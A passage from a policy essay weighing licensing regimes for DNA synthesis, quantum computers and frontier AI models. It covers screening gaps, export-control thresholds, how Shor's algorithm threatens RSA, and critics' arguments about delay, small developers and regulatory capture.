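Sentinel Bio, a funder of biosecurity projects, hopes that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers will screen both orders and customers, and that 90% will recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If exactly 80% screen and 90% of those recognise a dangerous order, a supplier chosen at random would refuse it only 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9). Refusing an order also does little good if the customer can try another company, so reporting it to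 a central authority matters as much as refusing it.

### Suppliers and machines abroad

An American rule can't cover every supplier. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* puts China's share of the world's DNA suppliers at about 34% and proposes adding screening to the two governments' talks on AI. It argues that neither side has a strong reason to object, since both would suffer in an epidemic and the cost falls on DNA companies rather than AI developers.

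China's Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, contains controls on instruments similar to Church's. Buyers of equipment that appears on an official list must register the purchase, and private individuals may not own such equipment. These rules cover a benchtop synthesizer only if it is on the list, and registering a purchase does not ensure that anyone checks what the machine makes.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory across the EU for sellers of synthetic DNA and benchtop machines. The European Parliament and national governments have to approve it before it becomes law. Britain's guidance of October 2024 asks suppliers and manufacturers to take similar steps but has no legal force.

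In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) also counts New Zealand among the countries working on the problem. She suggests that access to the American market could spread screening faster than diplomacy would, because foreign suppliers would adopt American standards to keep American customers. This should work for large exporters, but it would hardly affect a supplier that sells only in its own country or screens only its American orders.

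An international treaty already bans biological weapons. Alexanian, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids*, point out that the treaty applies to biological agents whatever their "origin or method of production", so it covers those made from synthetic DNA. But it binds governments, has no inspectors, and leaves each country to decide how to control private suppliers.

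### Used machines and small laboratories

According to 王, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told Science that the November policy covers only new DNA synthesizers, although many older ones are still in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back older machines or accept them as trade-ins, but does not require it. Some owners may decline these offers because they prefer a machine they can use without supervision.

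Resale makes the problem worse. Garfinkel and colleagues found used synthesizers for sale on auction sites, some from universities that could order DNA more cheaply than make it. They suggested recording each sale and formally retiring old machines, as aviation authorities do with aircraft. But a synthesizer is easier to hide than an aircraft, so a resale rule would depend mostly on honest sellers unless the machine needed the manufacturer's consent to run.

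A machine that needs such consent is easier to control when it changes owners, because the manufacturer can check the new owner before unlocking it. But the laboratory then depends on the manufacturer staying in business. If the company went bankrupt and its screening service closed, the machine would either stop working or have to run without checks. A licensing authority could require manufacturers to arrange for another screener to take over.

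The rules would burden small laboratories more than large ones. If complying cost each laboratory $2,000 a year in staff time, an institute that placed 2,000 orders would pay $1 per order, while a company that placed 50 would pay $40. Universities also have biosafety officers who can vouch for their scientists, whereas a start-up or community laboratory may have nobody a supplier would recognise. Esvelt expects the November policy to give biosafety officers a lot of extra work. Some will probably add checks that the government did not ask for, because one scientist's mistake can count against a whole institution.

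Good design could reduce these costs. Researchers already offer free automatic screening, which helps small suppliers. A laboratory that has proved its identity once could use the same credentials with every supplier. Joshua and colleagues make cheap and easy access for legitimate customers one of their targets for 2030. Licensing every owner of a synthesis machine would be harder on small laboratories. Garfinkel and colleagues noted that, unless the law exempted existing machines, a laboratory that was refused a licence would have to give up a machine it had already bought.

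## Licensing quantum computers

The harm people fear from quantum computers is much more specific than those they fear from AI or synthetic DNA. A powerful enough machine could break the public-key encryption that protects online banking, software updates and most private messages. The case for a licence depends on how close such a machine is, and on whether controlling the machines would be easier than replacing the encryption.

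### How the attack works

Public-key encryption lets strangers exchange secrets over an open line. Each user publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a private key that decrypts it. In RSA, one of the most common systems, the public key contains a number *N*, which its owner made by multiplying two secret prime numbers. Anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. In RSA-2048, *N* has about 617 decimal digits, and no known method could factor it on ordinary computers in a useful amount of time.

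In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a method that a quantum computer could use to factor a number *N* by finding a repeating pattern. For example, if *N* is 15 and the second number chosen is 7, dividing successive powers of 7 by 15 leaves the remainders 7, 4, 13 and 1, which then repeat. Because the pattern repeats every four steps, 15 divides 7⁴ − 1, which equals (7² − 1) × (7² + 1), or 48 × 50. The prime factors of 15 are then the largest number that divides both 15 and 48, which is 3, and the largest that divides both 15 and 50, which is 5.

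For a real key, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to step through. A quantum computer can put a vast range of powers into one combined state and make the wrong pattern lengths cancel out, so that a measurement gives a strong clue to the right one. Mathematicians call this step order finding. An ordinary computer can do the rest of the calculation. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) sets out the argument for RSA-2048 in Lean, a language that lets software check proofs.

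A variant of the method breaks elliptic-curve encryption, which uses shorter keys and protects many websites, phones and cryptocurrencies. Ciphers in which both sides already share a secret key are much safer, because the best known quantum attack on them gives a far smaller advantage, which a longer key offsets.

Spy agencies may already be copying encrypted messages and storing them until they have a quantum computer that can read them, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". This matters for diplomatic cables and medical records, which may still be sensitive in twenty years. Forged digital signatures, which could make a malicious software update look genuine, become a danger only once such a computer exists.

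### How large the machine would have to be

In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, Gidney and Ekerå (2019) estimated that breaking one RSA-2048 key would take 20 million physical qubits. They assumed a flat grid in which each qubit interacts only with its neighbours and one operation in a thousand goes wrong. Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (2025) cut the estimate to under a million on similar hardware. The machine would need about 1,400 logical qubits, each made from several hundred physical ones. The reduction came from better algorithms and error correction, not better hardware. Over the six years between the papers, the estimated number of qubits needed halved about every 17 months on average.

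Estimates from 2026 are lower still, but most assume different hardware. The Pinnacle design needs fewer than 100,000 superconducting qubits. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), by Ryan Babbush and colleagues, points out that each qubit would need links to ten others, and that such a machine might be harder to build than a larger one with simpler wiring. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) assumes single atoms as qubits. Despite the title, it estimates that breaking RSA-2048 would take about 67,000 or 102,000 qubits, depending on how many operations run in parallel. The lowest figure comes from *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026), which assumes superconducting qubits designed to suppress one of the two main types of error.

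| Hardware assumed | Key broken | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting grid, 2019 estimate | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Superconducting grid, 2025 estimate | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Pinnacle, 2026 | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month |
| Cat qubits, 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
| Cat qubits, faster version | RSA-2048 | About 611,000 | 1.25 hours |
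| Superconducting, 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | Minutes |

*A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) fits a smooth exponential decline through published estimates of this kind. The curve is a poor guide to when a machine will arrive, because it mixes progress in mathematics with increasingly optimistic assumptions about hardware.

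Google's Willow chip has 105 physical qubits, and IBM built a chip with 1,121 in 2023. In 2025, physicists at the California Institute of Technology held about 6,100 atomic qubits in one array but had not yet used them together in a calculation. A code-breaking machine would also have to perform billions of operations reliably over hours or days.

The harm also depends on how fast a machine breaks keys. A machine that took a week per key could break about 50 a year, so its owner would choose targets carefully. One that broke an elliptic-curve key every ten minutes could break about 50,000 a year.

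### The export licence that already exists

The United States has required a licence to export powerful quantum computers since 6 September 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) bases the requirement on the number of physical qubits that the machine can control and connect, and on the average error of its C-NOT gate, an operation that flips one qubit depending on the state of another.

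| Physical qubits | Needs an export licence if the C-NOT error is |
|---|---|
| 34–99 | 0.01% or less |
| 100–199 | 0.1% or less |
| 200–349 | 0.2% or less |
| 350–499 | 0.3% or less |
| 500–699 | 0.4% or less |
| 700–1,099 | 0.5% or less |
| 1,100–1,999 | 0.6% or less |
| 2,000 or more | Anything |

The permitted error rises with size because a larger machine has more qubits to spare for correcting errors. The rule leaves out quantum annealers, which search for good solutions to scheduling and similar problems and can't run Shor's algorithm in the usual way.

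Suppose an American company builds a machine with 150 qubits and a C-NOT error of 0.08%. It falls in the second row, and its error is below the limit, so the company needs a licence to export it. Officials would start from a presumption of refusal for a buyer in China or Russia, and decide case by case for one in Brazil. Countries that have adopted equivalent controls can qualify for an exception, which lets the company export to them without applying. If the error were 0.12%, or the machine had only 99 qubits, this entry would not cover it. Google has put the average two-qubit error of one version of its Willow chip at about 0.3%, so on that figure the chip would fall outside the table too.

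At home, the company may build a machine of any size, run it and sell it to an American customer without anyone's permission. The export licence is therefore very different from the producer's licence in *The Coming Wave*.

The rule also covers parts, including powerful cryogenic refrigerators, low-noise amplifiers and specially purified silicon. Employers would normally need a licence to share controlled technology with a Chinese or Russian employee in the United States. But the bureau issued a general licence for quantum work, because more than half of American degrees in the field go to temporary residents. Employers must instead report such sharing every year. Celia Merzbacher, who heads an American quantum industry group, told Reuters that small companies might avoid the paperwork by hiring only Americans, according to Income Magazine's *SUA impun noi restricţii pentru exporturile de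 tehnologie avansată*.

Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and several other allied countries have adopted rules that Nguyen (2025) calls "virtually identical". The rules are separate national laws because the Wassenaar Arrangement, the international group that would normally agree on a shared control list, works by consensus, and Russia has reportedly blocked new entries. The EU added quantum computers to its list in November 2025, according to Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*. The National Law Review's *EU export control list update* shows that the next revision, a year later, dealt mainly with chips.

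It is unclear how much these controls delay China. RUSI, a British defence think tank, notes that even a refrigerator for a Chinese research group now faces the presumption of refusal, but argues that the controls also pushed Chinese laboratories to work with domestic suppliers, which sped up the growth of an independent supply chain. European companies also complain about delays, but Ivezic (2026) notes in *Quantum Export Controls* that their trade body offers no data on how long licences take.

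### What a qubit count leaves out

The lowest threshold, 34 qubits, is far below anything dangerous. Describing that many qubits takes 2³⁴ numbers, or about 275 gigabytes at 16 bytes each, so a large ordinary server can simulate them. The bureau doesn't claim otherwise, and chose 34 because that many good qubits show "a high level of technological sophistication". The table measures how advanced a builder is, which makes sense if the aim is to preserve a lead over China, but it is a poor guide to whether anyone's messages are at risk. Nguyen similarly argues that the 2,000-qubit threshold is based more on beliefs about what such machines might do than on what they can do.

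The top entry in the table sets no limit on the error rate, although the bureau's explanation mentions an error of about 1% for machines of 2,000 qubits. Common error-correction methods stop working when errors are much more frequent than that, so the rule could cover a large machine that is useless for breaking codes.

Physical qubits are also a poor common unit. Published designs for breaking the same RSA key use from about 23,000 to 20 million physical qubits, depending on the type of qubit, how the qubits connect and how long the owner will wait. A better algorithm can make a machine more dangerous without any change to the hardware, a problem that also affects compute thresholds for AI. A hardware licence can do little about the algorithms. Babbush and colleagues withheld the circuits for their elliptic-curve attack but published a proof that the circuits existed. According to *Brief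 introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026), an independent and fully public design that needs similar computing resources appeared three months later.

A threshold based on logical qubits and reliable operations would reflect the danger much better. Gidney's 2025 design needs about 1,400 logical qubits and 6.5 billion of the most demanding type of operation, spread over roughly nine runs. A government could require a licence well below that, say at 500 logical qubits and 100 million operations. Examiners could check a machine's capability by having it solve a smaller version of the problem. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* proposes one such benchmark, a 512-bit problem that would take about 6,700 cat qubits and 21 minutes. The third and fourth premises of the aviation argument, on definition and testing, are therefore easier to meet for quantum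 computers than for AI, though a builder could still hide its best result.

### Renting instead of buying

Most people who use a quantum computer do so remotely, sending a program over the internet and receiving the results. Export controls on hardware do not stop foreign customers from doing this.

The Commerce Department acted against the same loophole for AI chips in November 2026. But the rule, as described in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), covers advanced chips and the computers that contain them, and quantum computers have separate entries on the control list. The legal status of renting out a quantum computer therefore seems unchanged. The National Law Review's *Quantum Computing Is Here — and So Are Compliance Risks for Government Contractors* (2026) advises companies to check whether their cloud services could count as cross-border transfers, which suggests that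 the law is unsettled.

Remote access gives a quantum computer's owner a chance to notice misuse. An attack on RSA-2048 would occupy a very large machine for hours or days, and few legitimate programs would look like it. The owner could verify customers and refuse suspicious jobs, much as DNA synthesis companies do. But customers could try to disguise the program, and cryptographers have designed methods, known as blind quantum computing, that hide a calculation from the machine's owner. Banning these methods would also take away the protection they give to honest customers' trade secrets.

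### An agency for quantum technology

The most ambitious proposal comes from Mauritz Kop, who founded a Stanford centre on responsible quantum technology. In *Towards an Atomic Agency for Quantum-AI* (2025), he suggests a UN treaty on quantum technology and an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. In 2022, he and the technology writer Vivek Wadhwa took a stronger position than most people in the field in *Why Quantum Computing Is Even More Dangerous Than Artificial Intelligence*. They mocked the AI of the day for failing at simple tasks. That comparison is now outdated, but their argument about encryption doesn't depend on it.

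Quantum computers have no single ingredient that inspectors could weigh, as they do uranium. One design needs extreme cold, another needs lasers and trapped atoms, and a photonic machine creates its qubits while running and then discards them. Inspectors could still visit the few sites with very large machines. The greater difficulty is that governments are the most likely code-breakers. A treaty would work only if intelligence agencies let foreign inspectors examine machines built to read foreign messages, and no country has much reason to be the first to allow that.

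Similarly, a national licence would bind Google and IBM but not a foreign spy agency, and a government is unlikely to refuse its own spy agency a licence.

Kop has also supported less strict measures. *A Principled Approach to Quantum Technology* (Kop, 2025) recommends that developers assess the risks of their own products, and *A Strategic Framework for the European Quantum Act* (Kop and Forrest) calls for technical standards to come first. The European Commission presented its Quantum Act in November 2026. UA.News' *EU plans to exclude Chinese companies from quantum procurement* describes support for industry and limits on Chinese bidders for public contracts, neither of which would require builders to seek permission.

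### Replacing the encryption

People can protect their data from quantum code-breaking without any controls on quantum computers. In August 2024 NIST published three standards for post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers and relies on mathematical problems that Shor's algorithm doesn't solve. One standard protects the exchange of keys, and the other two protect digital signatures. The key-exchange standard relies on the difficulty of solving a large set of equations that contain small random errors.

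Nobody has proved that these problems are hard. In 2022 researchers broke SIKE, a rival candidate that had survived several rounds of NIST's competition, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Many companies therefore combine old and new encryption, so that an attacker has to break both. In a draft timetable of November 2024, NIST proposed discouraging the use of RSA-2048 and similar keys after 2030 and forbidding government systems to use them after 2035. In *The Quantum Revolution*, Freymann, Orbell and colleagues (2026) call the new cryptography the practical hedge against later decryption of stored messages and regard the 2035 target as the minimum the government should aim for.

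The argument from aviation is weaker for quantum computers than for AI or DNA synthesis because potential victims can protect themselves. The state has to control aircraft because people living under a flight path can't protect their homes from a falling airliner, but a bank can protect itself from every quantum computer, including secret and foreign ones, by replacing its encryption. The harm is also narrow and well understood, so officials don't need a licensing system to discover what it might be.

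Only a few organisations are trying to build very large quantum computers, so they would be easy to supervise, but they depend on a wide international industry. Goldstuck's *Quantum industry faces cross-border puzzle* reports that 90% of 160 quantum companies surveyed in 15 countries rely on foreign suppliers. Licensing every company that makes part of a quantum computer would burden many companies without affecting the ability to break codes.

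The best reply is that replacing encryption takes a long time and will never be complete. Large organisations often don't know everywhere they use RSA. Satellites, industrial controllers and cars may stay in service for decades with software that is hard to update. Bitcoin owners who have lost their keys can't move their coins to safer addresses. New encryption standards also can't protect messages that somebody has already copied.

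A licence might help by delaying the first code-breaking machine. Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 20 years, an attacker copies all its traffic, and the hospital finishes replacing its encryption at the start of 2034. A machine that arrived at the start of 2035 would expose 19 years of records that should still be secret, going back to the start of 2015. If licensing delayed the machine until the start of 2038, 16 years of such records would be exposed. The hospital would get the same benefit by finishing its replacement three years earlier, and that would work against every attacker, including those using machines whose builders ignored the licensing rules.

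Delay is the only protection for equipment that can't change its encryption, so a narrow licence has some merit here. It could apply to anyone who operates a machine above a threshold of logical qubits and reliable operations, and require them to secure the machine and check who uses it. No such machine is publicly known, so the rule would impose little burden at first. It would also require companies to tell the government when they got close to the threshold, giving everyone still using the old encryption some warning.

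## Costs, competition and regulatory capture

Premise 6 of the aviation argument is that the gain in safety exceeds the cost. For a single AI model, that means

Δ*p* × *H* > *D* + *C*

Here Δ*p* is how much the licence lowers the chance of a disaster, and *H* is the harm the disaster would do. *D* is the value of what people lose while they wait for the model, and *C* is what the developer spends on complying. Suppose each month of waiting costs the public $2 billion and a disaster would cost $1 trillion. Leaving *C* aside, a one-month review pays for itself if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 1 in 500. A one-year review would have to lower it by more than about 1 in 42.

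Nobody can measure Δ*p* for AI with any confidence, so critics of licensing mostly argue about its drawbacks. They say it would delay useful products, burden small companies, give large ones influence over the rules, and let other countries catch up.

### Delay

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, two American critics of technology regulation, argued against licensing AI in 2023 in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* (R Street Institute). They returned to the subject in 2026 in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (Out of Control), after a White House adviser compared possible AI reviews to drug approval. Their main example is propranolol, a beta blocker used to treat heart conditions. The FDA approved it three years after it went on sale in Europe, then took years longer to approve it for high blood pressure. Thierer and Chilson say experts estimate that such delays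 lead to thousands of deaths a year. Officials have a reason to be too cautious, because they are blamed when a drug they approved does harm but not for the "invisible graveyard" of patients who died waiting.

Thierer and Chilson also point out that a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to get from discovery to registration, while AI models often last 10 to 15 months. But laboratory research and clinical trials take up most of those years, and a careful company would do some of that work anyway. The American AI reviews of 2026 took weeks. People waiting for a new AI model can also keep using the old one, whereas a heart patient in the mid-1960s had no earlier beta blocker to take. If every model had to wait a month, users would stay a month behind the technology, which is a real but fairly small drawback.

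A long wait for approval could also make AI less safe. Helen Toner of Georgetown University told Politico that many of the most worrying risks come from how developers use models internally. Barriers to release would mean companies have advanced models for longer before independent experts can examine them. This is a good argument for examining models before release as well as at release, but a weaker one against licensing.

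### What faster drug approval did

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. Approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 months in 2002. In *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the fall to the 1992 law and its renewal.

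*Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) compares the benefits and harms of faster drug approval. It uses sales figures and the dates on which drugs entered and left the market to value earlier access, and estimates the combined gain to patients and companies at $18 billion to $31 billion, equivalent to 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. It attributes the loss of at most about 56,000 years of life to drugs that companies submitted under the faster system and later withdrew for safety reasons. The lowest estimate of the gain is about three times the highest estimate of the loss.

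These numbers are less reliable than they appear. The years of life gained were converted from a monetary value, not counted from patients who survived. The estimate of harm leaves out drugs that stayed on sale with new safety warnings. NBER's *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* adds that the calculation combines all types of drugs and covers only applications submitted by September 2002.

The deadlines may also have done harm. Daniel Carpenter, who later co-wrote the study of approval regulation for AI, has examined them with colleagues. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes an early study that compared approval times before and after the deadlines took effect, covering every new type of drug molecule the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. Under a 1997 revision, the FDA had 10 months for a standard review and 6 for a priority one. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues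 (2012) found that approvals cluster just before the deadline, and that drugs approved then have more safety problems, including withdrawals and severe warnings.

Reviewers probably leave difficult drugs until last, which could explain part of this pattern. But the Cato Institute's *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, a summary of research by Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li, describes similar rushes at the end of the month and the year, when no rule requires a decision. Among other remedies, it suggests reviewing some drugs from busy periods a second time before final approval.

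The main lesson of the drug studies for AI is that more reviewers can greatly shorten the wait for approval, probably with a net benefit. The studies provide little evidence about catastrophes, because a bad drug mostly harms the people who take it and its maker can withdraw it, so the worst case is much smaller than an engineered epidemic. Even the faster drug reviews took 14 months, which would be far too slow for AI because a model stays current for only about that long.

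An AI regulator would need deadlines measured in weeks and enough staff to meet them. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and asks for at least $100 million a year. Five frontier developers could cover $100 million by paying $20 million each, although critics of the fees that drug companies pay the FDA warned that such fees would make the agency too dependent on the companies it reviews.

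A deadline also needs a rule for what happens when the regulator misses it. Beier and MacCarthy model their automatic approval on American merger review, in which companies can go ahead if officials don't act in time. Khan suggests a limited extension instead. Merger law allows something similar, because officials can restart the waiting period by asking for more information.

### Nuclear plants and small aircraft

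Critics of licensing often cite American nuclear power. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work preparing its application for design approval. It got approval, but its first American project was cancelled in November 2023 as the expected price of the electricity rose.

Nuclear construction has a worse record, and licensing explains only part of it. In February 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which their owners expected to cost about $14 billion. The second entered service in 2024, about seven years late, and by then the project had cost more than $30 billion. Most of the overrun came after the licence was issued, as contractors redid faulty work and the reactors' designer went bankrupt.

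In a 2020 study of five decades of American reactor costs, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that soft costs, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. In 2016 Jessica Lovering and colleagues compared 349 reactors in seven countries and found that costs fell in South Korea, which also licenses its reactors. However, their figures exclude interest during construction, and a slow regulator does the most financial damage by adding to that interest.

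Waiting for approval costs an AI developer less than it costs a company building a nuclear reactor. A half-built reactor earns nothing, but an AI developer can use the same chips to serve customers with its old model while the new one is under review. The nuclear industry's experience is more useful as a warning against changing the rules halfway through a project, which is expensive. An AI authority could avoid this expense by setting the requirements for a model before training starts, but it would need an exception for dangers discovered during training.

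Castro's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* contrasts the five to nine years that FAA reviews of airliners take with AI development cycles of a few months. Manufacturers spend much of the review period building and flying prototypes, which they would need to do anyway. Two companies make most of the world's large airliners, but developing a new airliner costs many billions of dollars, so the market would probably be concentrated even without certification.

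Small aircraft give clearer evidence that approval can be too expensive. An angle-of-attack indicator warns a pilot before the wing stalls, which is a common cause of fatal crashes. Military and commercial aircraft had used these devices for decades, but the cost of certification discouraged private owners from installing them until the FAA simplified approval in 2014. In 2004 the agency had also begun letting makers of very light two-seat planes declare that their designs met industry standards instead of getting a type certificate. That exemption is fairly safe for bystanders because a light plane can do only limited damage, but the damage from a small developer's AI model has no such natural limit.

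### Fixed costs and small developers

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology in 2023, Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that licensing would leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models. Besides the effect on prices, they worried that thousands of applications running on one model would all share its security flaws, and that every employer using the model might reject a job applicant whom it rates badly.

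Licensing favours large companies because many of its costs, such as lawyers, secure computers and outside testers, don't depend on a developer's size. Suppose that complying costs any developer $20 million a year. The table shows that cost as a share of three invented training budgets.

| Yearly training budget | Share if everyone needs a licence | Share if developers below $500 million are exempt |
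|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 40% | 0% |
| $510 million | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| $5 billion | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Without an exemption, the small developer would probably give up or sell itself to a bigger one. Some developers could not afford to comply. Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that Falcon, one of the best open-weight models of 2023, took two months to train on fewer than 400 chips and could have cost less than $1 million, a twentieth of the compliance cost in the example.

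Most current proposals exempt small firms. Anthropic's June 2026 framework sets its revenue threshold at $500 million a year. *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, Anthropic's earlier proposal for disclosure rules, suggested about $100 million.

An exemption only delays the barrier until a company outgrows it. In the example, a developer with a budget of $490 million that wanted to spend $20 million more on training would also have to spend $20 million on compliance, doubling the cost of expansion. Khan makes the same criticism of OpenAI's blueprint, which is meant to spare start-ups but would work as a "tollbooth" when one of them reached the frontier. Lawmakers could phase in the duties, as the FRONTIER Act's three tiers do, or pay for a company's first tests.

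Delay can hurt a small company more than fees do. A start-up with one product and a year's cash would spend a quarter of that cash during a three-month review, while a large competitor would still earn revenue from its existing models. A strict deadline for the regulator would therefore help small developers most.

Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that licensing is infeasible, because training costs fall and malicious developers can ignore the law. Licensing could still concentrate the industry if honest start-ups obeyed the law and dishonest ones didn't, although a rule that nobody can enforce seems unable to keep anyone out. With a high threshold, the effect on competition would be much smaller than they suggest, because training costs already keep all but a few companies away from the frontier, and companies that only build applications on licensed models wouldn't need their own licence.

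### Who writes the rules

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates instead of the public. Thierer and Chilson argue in their 2023 essay that the risk is highest for agencies that regulate a single industry, because the agency and its established companies both dislike disruption. Companies that help write the first rules can choose ones that cost their rivals more. Thierer and Chilson prefer that existing agencies handle AI in their own fields, such as transport and medicine. This approach works for most uses of AI, but no existing agency is responsible for whether a general-purpose model can help someone make a virus.

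AI regulation is especially vulnerable to capture because developers have most of the expertise. Khan notes that a credible government evaluator would have to hire people who have worked at frontier companies, and some would expect to go back. She is more concerned about the tests CAISI and the industry would develop together under OpenAI's blueprint, since whoever writes them decides in practice what counts as dangerous. A neutral law based on tests written by the industry would be, in her words, "in effect, an industry regime".

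The leading developers have asked for regulation, which makes people suspicious. Altman asked senators for a licensing agency in 2023, and Brookings reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon said something similar. When Amodei proposed a regime like the FAA's in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing.

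Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, puts this suspicion in economic terms. He doesn't doubt that Altman's worries about safety are sincere, but he quotes Harold Demsetz's remark that utilities have often sought regulation "because of the inconvenience of competition". Narayanan and Kapoor said more bluntly that the lobbying for licences could itself be seen as regulatory capture.

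A more charitable reading is that a developer may believe its models are dangerous but fear that a less careful rival will overtake it if it slows down, so it wants a rule that binds them both. Anthropic's framework gives this reading some support. A company that mainly wanted to hold back start-ups would have asked for a low threshold, and it would hardly have suggested letting the government block the company's own products. But Anthropic's main competitors are other large companies, and it may expect to meet a strict standard more cheaply than they can because it already does much of the required work.

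OpenAI's behaviour is hard to explain either as an attempt to block competitors or as a response to fear. It gave up on licensing, and with it the government's veto, just as Congress was becoming more willing to legislate and models were becoming more dangerous. Perhaps companies ask for rules they can easily comply with. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills have failed, while more modest ones that mirror what the industry already does have become law. That could be capture, or legislators may have copied the only practices anyone had tried.

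Developers might also want a licence because it would help them sell. The AI Now Institute says the FDA turned a market full of "snake oil salesmen" into one that draws people to the United States to buy drugs. When buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, they distrust both, and honest sellers lose business. An AI licence could help in the same way, but only with the risks the review covers. A hospital mostly wants to know whether a model will misread a scan, which a review limited to weapons and loss of control wouldn't assess. Sexton adds that clearance is worth something to customers only if officials judged the model on the evidence and not on the developer's relations with the White House.

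None of these motives settles whether a licence is a good idea. Smoke alarm manufacturers gain from laws that require alarms, and the alarms still save lives. It makes more sense to judge a proposal by how it limits the industry's influence. Khan wants regulators to publish their test methods, have independent experts check them and keep the final say over their content. Under Anthropic's framework, the government would rate outside evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, so that companies can't choose a lenient one. Lorica warns against copying credit rating agencies, which gave top grades to bad mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis while collecting fees from the banks that issued them. He prefers Underwriters Laboratories, an American organisation with a long history of testing how products fail.

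The risk of capture should also be weighed against what would exist without a licence. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, thinks a formal licensing agency would probably suffer from capture, political interference and legal uncertainty. Yet it calls the informal approvals of 2026 "somehow worse than a formal licensing process", because a law would at least require public reasons and a right of appeal. It wants Congress to set narrow criteria that apply only to significant risks. This position weakens the case for keeping the informal approvals, though it falls well short of endorsing a licence.

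### Countries without a licence

Castro argues that American developers would bear the costs of approval while foreign developers carried on as before. He says criminals would lose little, because foreign open-weight models would remain available online. He compares this to restrictions on encryption, which burden mainstream American providers while determined criminals get the same tools elsewhere. Thierer and Chilson expect some developers to move abroad to avoid a slow review.

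If the law required a licence for every model on sale in the United States, a company that wanted American customers couldn't avoid it by moving abroad, just as airlines can't avoid FAA approval by buying foreign aircraft. But this would protect American developers only at home. A bank in Brazil could buy a new Chinese model immediately while the American one was still under review.

China, the competitor that American critics mention most, has its own approval system for public AI services. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, treats China's registration rule as a warning because it became a licence in practice. China's use of a licence also weakens the argument that licensing would put the United States at a unique disadvantage, although China's system mostly checks for forbidden content.

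How far a licensing review sets a country back depends largely on which activity needs permission. If only releasing a model needs it, a developer can keep training its next model during the review, so the country loses some sales and practical experience but little research time. If training needs permission too, each month of waiting shortens the country's lead by a month. An American lead of eight months could survive a one-month review but not a one-year review.

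Foreign competition also limits the benefit of a licence. If foreign developers are eight months behind and publish their models openly, blocking a dangerous American model keeps its abilities from criminals for about eight months. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly concluded that licensing would "at most, buy a few years of time". Software companies could use eight months to find and fix many of the flaws such a model would exploit, but a defence against engineered epidemics would take much longer to build.
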